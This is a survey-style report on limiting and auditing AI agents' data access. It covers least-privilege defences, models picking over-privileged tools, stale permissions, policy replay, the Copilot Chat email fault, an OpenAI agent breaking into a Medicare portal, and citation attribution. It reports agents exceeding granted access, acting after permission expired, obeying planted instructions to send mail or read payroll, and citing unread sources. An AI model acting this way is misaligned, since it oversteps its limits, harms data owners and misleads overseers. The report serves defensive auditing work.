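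The usual test scores don't show leakage. Progent and AC4A differed by less than 0.009 in leakage, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. CaMeL's leakage was low partly because it refused 41.5% of the calls that a task could reasonably have made at that point, compared with 8.8% for Permission Assistant.

Auto mode allowed more than half of the unneeded calls, though it was better at blocking the most harmful ones. For an assistant that only reads, the column with equal weights is probably the better guide.

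The tests also support Progent's practice of updating its policy during a task. When Sharma and colleagues kept the first policy unchanged, leakage rose from 0.10 to 0.16 while sufficiency hardly changed.

The ranking of the first four defences is uncertain because their confidence intervals all overlap, and three runs of AC4A on identical inputs gave leakage scores of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.10. Only Auto mode clearly differs from the others. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sufficiency fell for all four. AgentDojo's checks confirmed 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules about what a task needs.

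### Agents that choose more powerful tools

Ajar leaves out the agent's own choices. An agent may use excess permission without any attack, simply because it picks a broader tool than the task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, three with lower and three with higher privilege, and any of them could complete the task. If p(t) is a tool's privilege level, choosing tool h is over-privileged when some untried tool l could also do the job and

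p(l) < p(h).

The lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to test whether the agent would retry or switch to a more powerful tool. Within five turns, Qwen3-8B chose an over-privileged tool in 64.9% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 9.7%. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

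The scenarios closest to a document assistant's work involve access to more data than necessary. The rate in these scenarios was 54.5% for Qwen3-8B, 10.1% for GPT-5.2 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the rate. One small model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool privilege reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

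A company that uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can label the tools the model uses. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models the same 544 scenarios. They tested labels showing each tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, a written instruction to prefer the least privilege, the labels and instruction together, and a control label showing the tool's typical response time. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the largest gain in tasks completed without a higher-privilege tool.

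| What the model received | Higher-privilege tool before trying all lower ones | Higher-privilege tool at any point | Completed with lower-privilege tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

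The labels halved the rate in the first column, the measure Yang and colleagues used. But most of that improvement was a delay, because the model tried each lower-privilege tool once and then switched to a higher-privilege one. The measure doesn't count this as over-privileged, even though every lower-privilege tool would have worked on a second attempt. The original results may understate the problem. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

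Avoiding higher-privilege tools can also leave tasks unfinished. Without extra information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a higher-privilege tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of them. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once and then reported the failure.

Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforced limits. The labels have to come from a source that an attacker can't change, and the model can still ignore them.

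### Permissions that stay open after use

A permission that the agent needs at one step can be excessive at the next. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by comparing the permissions available at each step, A_t, with those the step needs, N_t:

exposure = Σ_t |A_t \ N_t|.

They separately count *stale* permissions, which an earlier step needed but the current and later steps do not. Suppose the contract assistant opens the contract, opens the amendment, and then saves a note, and each step needs one permission.

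| When the assistant has each permission | Unneeded permissions at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Exposure | Stale part of the exposure | Still open after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the task | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| From first use onwards | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only during the step that needs it | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the exposure in this case but doesn't reduce the part that comes from stale permissions. An OAuth token that gains scopes during a task has the same problem.

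Yu and colleagues found this pattern in 12 workflows they constructed, each with four to seven steps. Average exposure was 117.33 when the agent had every permission for that type of work, such as storage or email, 26 when it had all the task's permissions from the start, and 13 when it received them on demand. The stale part of the exposure was 13 in all three cases. Limiting permissions to a single step reduced both total exposure and the stale part to zero.

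They also tested a small model, Qwen2 7B, on an email task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. In every run, the model completed its original task and tried to send the second message. That message went out in all nine runs where permission to send was still open, and in none of the three where permission had expired.

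The experiment shows that expiry can stop an attack, but not how often it would do so in practice. It used one task and one model, and the repeated runs followed identical steps. The permission each step needed was also specified in advance, whereas a real policy layer would have to determine it.

Expiry gives less protection against misuse of what the agent has already read. After the assistant's permission to read a board paper expires, the text is still in its context window. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* therefore proposes treating the whole session as exposed to sensitive data until the system discards that context. It also proposes temporary permissions that draw on a limited budget for as long as the agent holds them, which gives it a reason to return them. How well this would work is still unknown.

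### When a task has several smallest permission sets

The figure of 398 unneeded documents assumes that the task needs one particular set of documents. But companies usually grant permissions in bundles, and two bundles may each be sufficient for the task, with neither smaller than the other.

Suppose the company grants access by folder, and both the contract and the amendment are in two folders: the supplier's file, which has 30 documents, and a legal department folder, which has 45. The folders share no other documents. Permission for either folder is enough, but it also gives access to 28 unneeded documents in the supplier's file or 43 in the legal folder. The supplier's file exposes fewer documents, but it may be the riskier choice if it contains bank details.

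Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines the problem precisely. If permission s covers the operations M(s), a grant F of one or more permissions covers

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over all s in F.

The grant F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F), meaning that it covers everything the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant covers only part of what it covers. A task has several minimal grants when each covers something that the others don't.

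Xu looked for tasks with more than one minimal grant in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. Such tasks made up between 29.8% and 33.3% of those for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and 3.2% of those for Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these figures don't measure how often working agents encounter such tasks.

One Google example is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two permissions is enough:

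| Permission | Operations covered | Operations that change something | Services covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first permission lets the agent change more, and the second lets it reach more services. Which one is safer depends on whether the company worries more about changes or disclosure.

A single privilege score can fail to distinguish between competing minimal grants. Microsoft rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4. Both grants get the same rating in 67.4% of competing pairs under one of the two main ways of granting access, and in 74.4% under the other. In one such pair, both permissions have the highest rating, 4, but one covers 355 addresses in the interface and the other covers 11.

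In 1,708 decisions, six models had to choose the sufficient grant with the least extra authority. They chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, which would be an almost perfect score on most tests of excess permission. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen grant on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one: the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the number of services, and access to administrative functions.

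The removal test in *SkillScope* can also give a misleading result when there are several ways to complete a task. If two documents each contain the full answer, the agent can still complete the task when either one is removed, so the test labels both unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them. An auditor should therefore remove both together before concluding that the task needed neither.

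Xu recommends showing the alternative minimal grants to the person who approves access. In the folder example, that person could then choose between granting access to the supplier's file, which contains bank details, and granting access to the legal folder, which contains more documents.

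## Finding reads that were not permitted

An unpermitted read can look like any other entry in the access log. The policy layer allowed the contract assistant to read the supplier's price list at 3 p.m. on 5 October, and the entry shows a successful read. An auditor has to repeat the access decision with the right information to discover that the assistant should not have received the document.

### Replaying the policy

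The auditor goes through the log as follows:

1. She takes an access record and notes the document, the employee, the agent, the task and the time of the read.
2. She restores the rules as they stood at that time. These include the policy version, the employee's groups, the assistant's clearance, the task grant and the document's access list at its source.
3. She runs the policy on these inputs.
4. If the result differs from the recorded decision, she adds the read to a list of disagreements.

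She should check refusals too, because the same errors can make the policy layer refuse a document that the assistant was entitled to read.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logs that link each user and query to the documents returned, so that software can compare those documents with what the user may see. This check is enough as long as permissions stay the same. If somebody has changed a group or an access list since the read, the check also needs the time of the read and the rules that applied then.

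Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gateway designed for such replays. It treats a decision as a function of the requested action A, the policy P and the state of the system S:

decision = f(A, P, S).

In Fatmi's example, an agent asks to send an email and the gateway defers the request until a person approves it. Replaying the request with the same three inputs results in another deferral, but replaying it with a stricter policy or a changed state results in a refusal. The gateway records only a hash of the state, so the company has to save the full state elsewhere. Fatmi, whose company develops Faramesh, measured 7,800 decisions a minute on one computer. At that rate, replaying the 80,000 daily reads of an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day would take about ten minutes.

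Suppose the auditor checks the contract question on 2 November. Since 5 October, the price list's owner has shared it with purchasing again, and the legal department has blocked everyone outside the department from reading the contract and an expired draft of it. The table shows her results for the seven reads in the access log.

| Document | Decision on 5 October | Replay with the permissions of 5 October, 3 p.m. | Replay with the permissions of 2 November |
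|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Contract | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Expired draft | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Four other documents | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The replay finds the one unpermitted read when it uses the old permissions, but with the current ones it misses that read and flags two reads that were permitted.

Small policy changes can make a policy too permissive, too strict or both. *Agenra* (2026) tested 67 small, systematic changes to policies for agents. Seven produced invalid policies, and 31 left the tested outcomes unchanged. Of the other 29, five allowed something they shouldn't have, 22 blocked legitimate work and two did both. Some rules also depend on earlier events. One change in the study raised an app's quota from five free messages to ten. Replaying the decision on somebody's seventh message would require the old quota and the number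 of messages already sent.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) describes a procedure that an auditor can use when an input can't be restored. It checks every part of a policy that the log can settle and returns the rest as a shorter policy. In one example, a patient named Alice asks for her medical record and receives a reply at time 11. The log records the reply but not whether an earlier one was feasible, so a person has to answer that question. If the company in the contract example had lost its history of group memberships, the remaining question would be whether the employee belonged to purchasing at 3 p.m. on 5 October, which the personnel department could probably answer.

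### What causes an unpermitted read

To find the cause, the auditor can run the replay twice, once with the data that the policy layer used and once with the correct data.

| Cause | Replay with the data used | Replay with the correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated copy of the access list | Allow | Refuse |
| Rule not applied on one path | Refuse | Refuse |
| Credential shared between users or tasks | Allow | Refuse, once the auditor knows the user and task |
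| Open door at the data store | No decision to replay | Refuse, if the owner has stated a rule |

The price list belongs in the first row, because the index still had the access list from the night before. An old approval can have the same effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security flaws in which a product exceeded an approval or a policy. In five, the approval stayed valid after somebody had changed a script, a setting or the policy itself. The study also ran customer service tasks in which an agent lost its permission to make a change late in the task. Each of four models had three unprotected runs, and in every run the agent made the change anyway and the benchmark's scorer gave it full marks. The auditor should therefore check each read against the permissions at the time of the read, even if somebody approved the request earlier.

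A shared credential hides violations from both the data store and anyone who replays the store's log. In an example from *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), an agent uses a shared account to fetch taxpayers' personal records that the user is not allowed to see. The account is allowed to read them, so a replay with the account's permissions finds no violation.

When several tasks share a credential, it can also allow reads that a particular task does not permit. In a test from *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a small model had to read an inventory file but encountered a planted instruction to read the payroll file as well. The model requested the payroll file. The request succeeded with a broad credential, but every policy limited to the task blocked it. An auditor who checked the read against only the broad credential's permissions would find no violation. To detect one, she would need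 the task grant, or at least a description of the task.

### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Copilot Chat summarized confidential emails against companies' rules because of a fault that left a rule unapplied on one path. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026. Microsoft's advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, named two affected folders, Sent Items and Drafts, and other folders appeared to be unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, 20 days after the first report. It did not say when the fault began.

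In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", but also that Copilot was supposed to exclude this content. Both statements can be true because a user's permissions are separate from her assistant's.

A replay that checks only the user's permissions would therefore find no violations. A replay that also checks the company's rule for Copilot would list every confidential email that Copilot read from the two folders, if the log contains those reads and the emails' labels. The spokesperson's remark that data protection policies "remained intact" is true only in the sense that nobody had changed them, since Copilot didn't apply them in these folders.

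A company can test for this kind of fault without waiting for an agent to read real confidential data. Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it after the fix. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. According to the site, Sent Items is an easy place to test because confidential messages routinely end up there. A company could place a labelled test message in every folder and repeat the questions after each software update.

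### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government data store through an unsecured interface. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use and had asked it to research Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, had left a flaw in the public reporting interface that let users run instructions on the server without an account or password.

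Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show when most of the parties learned of the breach. The dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, so the break-in was on 18 June, United States time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
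| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's senior advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The minister's team tells the prime minister's office, and Australia's AI Safety Institute also learns of the breach | 92 |
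| 24 September | The public learns of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | 97 |

OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between its discovery and its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had learned to inform the affected parties even when it had only partial information.

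Kwon agreed at the hearing that the portal's operator might never have noticed the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. If the server accepted the instructions as ordinary input, it made no access decision that anyone could replay. An auditor could still have compared the files the server sent out with a list of public files, if the server had logged what it sent.

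OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what its agents had done. It began this review after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. By October, it was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide.

An organization that relies on such a notice depends on the other party's account, which may change. OpenAI's email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, admitted unauthorized access to Australian government websites. The part of that statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Both accounts say the model did not access patient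 records. By 18 September, Services Australia was also checking its own logs to see whether the model had done more than the email described.

OpenAI says in the same statement that its agents found an exposed access key for a reporting system at a Victorian health agency and used it to retrieve configuration data and survey statistics. It says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. A replay can't settle this case, because an auditor can't identify an unpermitted read until the owner of the data has stated what it permits.

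### How long detection takes

Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a survey by Delinea, which sells access management software. The results suggest that late detection is common. About 51% of organizations said they check AI access against policy in real time. But when an agent last exceeded its intended scope, fewer than one in five detected it as it happened, and many took a day or longer. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who had authorized it.

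Delinea benefits if companies worry about these delays, and the answers are the respondents' own estimates. But the survey could also understate the problem, since respondents can't report a detection time for a read that nobody has discovered.

Checking in real time doesn't help if the check uses the wrong data, as it did for the price list. The index receives new access lists at 1 a.m., so a replay run just after that, using the time of each change, would find the 3 p.m. read ten hours late. Hourly replays would shorten the delay only if the software could get the changes directly from the source.

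A working real-time check may not stop a read if its rules are in audit mode. Scalzi notes that this is the default for real-time protection of agents in Microsoft Defender, and suggests adding a rule that blocks suspicious actions.

### Permitted reads without a good reason

Suppose the purchasing employee asks the assistant, out of curiosity, what the company pays a supplier that her neighbour owns. She and the assistant are both permitted to read the supplier's contract, and the task grant covers suppliers, so a replay shows no disagreement.

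Hospitals have long had this problem. Doctors and nurses need quick access to many patients' records, so a hospital can't easily restrict each person to a few. An auditor can instead look for a reason for each read. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) automated this search. It defined an explanation as a path through the hospital's database that connects the record to the person who opened it, such as an appointment between the patient and her doctor. The software learned common types of path from the data and looked for one that explained each entry in the access log. At the University of Michigan Health System, it could explain over 94% of accesses.

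The remaining accesses aren't necessarily improper, because a doctor may have advised a colleague without anyone recording it in the database. An explained access can still be improper, for instance if a nurse on the patient's ward opens the record out of curiosity. The method mainly reduces the number of reads that a person has to review.

A company could do the same with its assistant's reads. In the contract example, the task and the contract are connected because both name supplier 17. A rival supplier's price list would have no such connection to the task. But the task comes from the employee's question, and if a question counts as a reason for a read, asking about the neighbour is enough to justify reading about the neighbour. The auditor needs a connection that neither the employee nor the agent can create, such as a purchase order that the company has assigned to her.

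The number of unexplained reads may still be large. If 6% of the busy assistant's 80,000 daily reads were unexplained, somebody would have to review 4,800 a day. Grouping them by employee would help and could also reveal what *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* calls retrieval shotgunning, in which a user asks unusually broad questions to get as many documents as possible.

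## Tracing an answer to the sources that shaped it

The contract assistant read eight documents, but only two influenced its answer about the notice period. A model can also answer from what it learned in training and use none of the documents it read. The access log lists the same reads in either case, so the auditor needs other evidence to determine which documents, if any, influenced the answer.

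### A vocabulary for origins

*Provenance* is a record of what went into making something. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such records, called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) distinguishes *entities*, which are things such as files, from *activities*, which happen over time and use or produce entities. An *agent* in PROV is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity. In the contract example, the documents and the answer are entities, the call to the language model is an activity, and the assistant is an agent. Three relations connect them:

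- **used**: an activity began to make use of an entity, as when the model call used the amendment.
- **wasGeneratedBy**: an activity finished producing a new entity, as when the model call produced the answer.
- **wasDerivedFrom**: one entity came from another through some change or construction, as when the answer takes its notice period from the amendment.

If all eight documents entered the prompt, the company's records support eight "used" statements and one "wasGeneratedBy" statement, but not eight "wasDerivedFrom" statements. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Derivation also requires some influence, and PROV lets the people who write the record decide whether there was any.

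*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV vocabulary to AI agents. It defines an AIAgent as a kind of PROV agent, and records each tool run as an AgentTool activity and each model call as an AIModelInvocation. Each invocation uses a Prompt and generates a ResponseData entity, which the record attributes to the agent. When a tool depends on a model's output, PROV's wasInformedBy relation links the two activities. An engineer can then trace an output back through every response, prompt and piece of input data.

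The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics model simulates several ways to print the next layer, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice informs the next, so an error in one layer can affect many later ones, and the graph is meant to help an engineer find where the error began. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. For the contract assistant, such a graph would connect the answer to a prompt containing eight documents, but it wouldn't identify the two that shaped the answer.

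### Citations written by the model

The answer in the example cites three documents. A citation can fail because the agent never opened the source, because the source does not support the sentence, or because the model wrote the sentence from memory and added the source afterwards.

Software can check the access records to see whether the agent opened a cited source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna with web search opened no more than 19% of the pages it cited. The model may have seen short excerpts of the other pages in its search results, but an excerpt can omit a condition that limits a claim. The instructions for research agents in *Dr.Credit* (2026) allow an agent to cite only pages it has successfully visited, and seeing a page in search results doesn't count as a visit. If software enforces this rule,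 every cited source is in the read set.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. It also cites DRBench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, which checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The share that did ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

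A conclusion can have supporting citations and still go further than its sources. Singha Roy and colleagues used language models to collect the evidence for and against each conclusion from a report's own sources, then score how far the conclusion overstated that evidence. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. About a quarter of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially overstated, compared with 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research.

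None of these checks shows that a source influenced the answer. To test for influence, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original number had used its memory.

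| Model (billions of parameters) | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so readers can't identify answers from memory by looking for missing citations. *Post-rationalisation* means adding a source that agrees with an answer the model already had.

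The percentages depend on how far the new number is from the original. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 8.2% to 4.6%. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3%. In some of these cases, the model may therefore have read the passage and rejected an implausible date. An earlier version of the test left the original number in the titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The models are also small and old by current standards. Rates rose with size in the Qwen family, but nobody has shown that this continues in the largest models.

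A common automatic check asks a second model whether the cited passage supports the sentence. In this test, the check was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support it. This explains ordinary use well but doesn't fit their test, in which they had removed the original number from every passage. The cited text therefore contradicted each answer from memory, and a better checker should have detected this. So the check failed partly because the checker was poor at comparing numbers.

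An auditor could run the same test on the contract question. If the documents give a notice period of 90 days, she changes it to 75 in all of them and asks again. An answer of 75 days shows that the assistant took the figure from the documents, but not which document it used. A model is less likely to have memorized a private contract than a famous date, unless the company trained the model on its contracts. But if the model lacks the figure, it may still answer with a common notice period such as 30 days.

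### Removing a document and measuring the change

The auditor can test whether a document affected an answer by removing it and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for text in a model's context window. It distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which looks for the sources that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support it. If a model misreads a clause, no source supports its statement, but a contributive method should still find the clause.

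A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it could write next, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Let R be the answer, Q the question and C the set of documents in the prompt. The score of document i is the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability when software removes that document:

score(i) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q)

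Suppose the contract gives a notice period of 60 days, the amendment changes it to 90, and the assistant answers 90. With all eight documents in the prompt, the probability of that answer is 0.90. This probability and those below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Document removed | Probability of the same answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 0.03 | 3.40 |
| Contract | 0.30 | 1.10 |
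| Expired draft | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Any one of the other five | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The amendment matters most, because without it the assistant would probably answer 60. The contract matters too, since the amendment makes less sense on its own. The expired draft has a negative score because it gives a different period, which made the answer slightly less likely. The threshold for counting a source as used is a choice. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant if removing it changes the answer's probability by a factor of at least two. Under that rule, the used set is the contract and the amendment.

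Now suppose that one of the other five documents is a letter that also gives the new period of 90 days.

| Documents removed | Probability of the same answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Letter | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Amendment and letter | 0.03 | 3.40 |

When two documents contain the same information, each scores almost nothing because the other can replace it. The removal test in *SkillScope* has the same weakness. Company files contain a lot of this repetition, in drafts, attachments and forwarded emails.

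ContextCite removes random combinations instead, and it usually works with sentences rather than documents. In one example with 98 sentences, it needed only 32 combinations. For each combination it computes the probability p of the original answer and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear formula,

b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 if it wasn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

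Using random combinations of sources reduces the problem of repetition. Each copy of a fact is in half of the combinations. With two copies, removing one has its full effect when the other is missing, so each copy's score is about half of the full effect. With five copies, the other four are all missing in only one combination in 16, so each copy's score falls to about a sixteenth of the full effect.

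The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members, avoids this dilution. It averages a document's effect over every order in which software could add the documents to the prompt. Five identical copies of a document each get a fifth of the credit. *MaxShapley* (2025) applies the rule to search engines that write answers, aiming to credit sources fairly. An exact calculation requires testing 256 combinations for 8 documents and more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) says the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step in that paper's own method also assumes that the documents are independent, which it calls unrealistic because documents found for the same question tend to overlap.

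In its original tests, ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sentences as well as or better than several alternatives with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. When the researchers planted malicious instructions that changed the model's response, it ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Such a ranking could help an auditor who suspects that a supplier's letter misled the assistant.

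Detecting an answer from memory is harder. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their method to attribute such an answer to no source. Abbas and colleagues used their altered passages to test this expectation and ten other measures, including some based on ConSens and SelfCite (both from 2025) and TrustMargin (2026). They scored each by how often it ranked a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

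| What the method measures | Average score over six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's prediction of the disputed number when all passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same change over the whole sentence (ConSens) | 0.70 |
| How well the cited passage alone produces the sentence (SelfCite) | 0.67 |
| Effect of removing one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| Effect of removing the cited passage (SelfCite) | 0.59 |
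| Whether a passage supports the sentence | 0.51 |
| Difference in likelihood between answers (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |

The researchers ran the published ContextCite system only on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it scored 0.507. They rebuilt the other measures instead of running the published systems, and none of these systems was designed to detect when a model answers from memory. Removing a passage to see how much less likely a fact becomes works poorly because the fact stays likely if the model remembers it or another passage repeats it. The drop is then small even if the model took the fact from the removed passage.

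Even the best measure mostly detects which answers the model could produce from memory. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the answers without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. The measure also requires the disputed number to be specified. When software considered every number in the answer instead, the score for this model fell from 0.760 to 0.668. At best, 45% of the flagged answers came from memory, so most warnings would be false.

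All the probability-based methods need probabilities that, as Abbas and colleagues note, aren't available from the leading commercial models, so companies often can't use them. A company could instead ask the question many times with and without a document and count how often the answer changes. Twenty runs without each of the eight documents in turn, plus twenty with all of them, would take 180 calls, and the company could still miss small effects. It would also need the model version that gave the original answer and the documents as they were at the time.

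### Labels that travel with the data

Software can avoid estimating influence if it records everything that could have had any. It gives each document a label and passes the label on to whatever the model produces after reading it. This is *information-flow control*. If S(x) is the set of sources on the label of x, the rule is

S(x) = ⋃ S(y), over everything y in the context when the model produced x.

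In the contract example, the answer's label lists all eight documents. Under this rule, a label includes every document that influenced the answer through the context window, provided every document has a correct label. But here the label also includes six documents that had no influence. The number of such documents grows during a conversation, because earlier answers stay in the context. After ten questions with eight new documents each, the latest answer's label would list 80 documents.

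Labels can also carry restrictions. A *confidentiality label* limits who may receive the data, and an *integrity label* shows how far to trust it. If an answer combines several documents, only people who may read all of them should see it:

readers(answer) = ⋂ readers(d), over all documents d on the label.

The assistant had read a price list that the purchasing department was no longer allowed to see. If the labels were up to date, this rule would stop the purchasing employee from seeing the answer to her question, even though the price list didn't affect that answer.

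Two well-known designs try to keep labels narrow. FIDES, as Shah and Kathrotia describe it, passes both kinds of label through messages, tool arguments and outputs. It can also replace a sensitive tool output with a named variable, so the model can pass the content to another tool without reading it. CaMeL has a model write a short program from the user's request, and an interpreter tracks where each value in the program came from. An email address from the company directory can therefore keep a different label from the text of a supplier's letter. Both designs work best when the agent moves data between tools. To answer a question about a notice period, a model has to read the contract, and the label on its output must cover the contract and everything else the model read with it.

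Other systems label an output only with the inputs that seem to have influenced it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called PIF. Shah and Kathrotia describe another, RTBAS, in which a model judges which earlier text an action depends on. It prevented all targeted attacks in AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness. Such labels are more useful because they are shorter, but they may omit a real source when the estimate is wrong. A company that wants to list every possible source has to accept the longer labels.

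### When software rewrites the sources

Labels and citations depend on a connection between a piece of text and its origin. That connection can break when software summarizes a long prompt to save space. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a summarizer that reduced the retrieved text to 8% of its length. The model's citations were correct 86% of the time when checked against the summaries, but only 12% of the time when checked against the original passages. Selecting sentences from the originals instead of rewriting them raised the second figure to between 43% and 49%, but the answers got worse as the selection got shorter. The same language model both found the matching passages and judged the citations, and no human checked its accuracy, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

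If software combines trust labels cautiously, one untrusted source among many turns of a conversation makes the whole summary untrusted, as Shah and Kathrotia point out. They suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately or tracking the source of each claim. Software can also replace old tool results with placeholders and keep the originals in storage.

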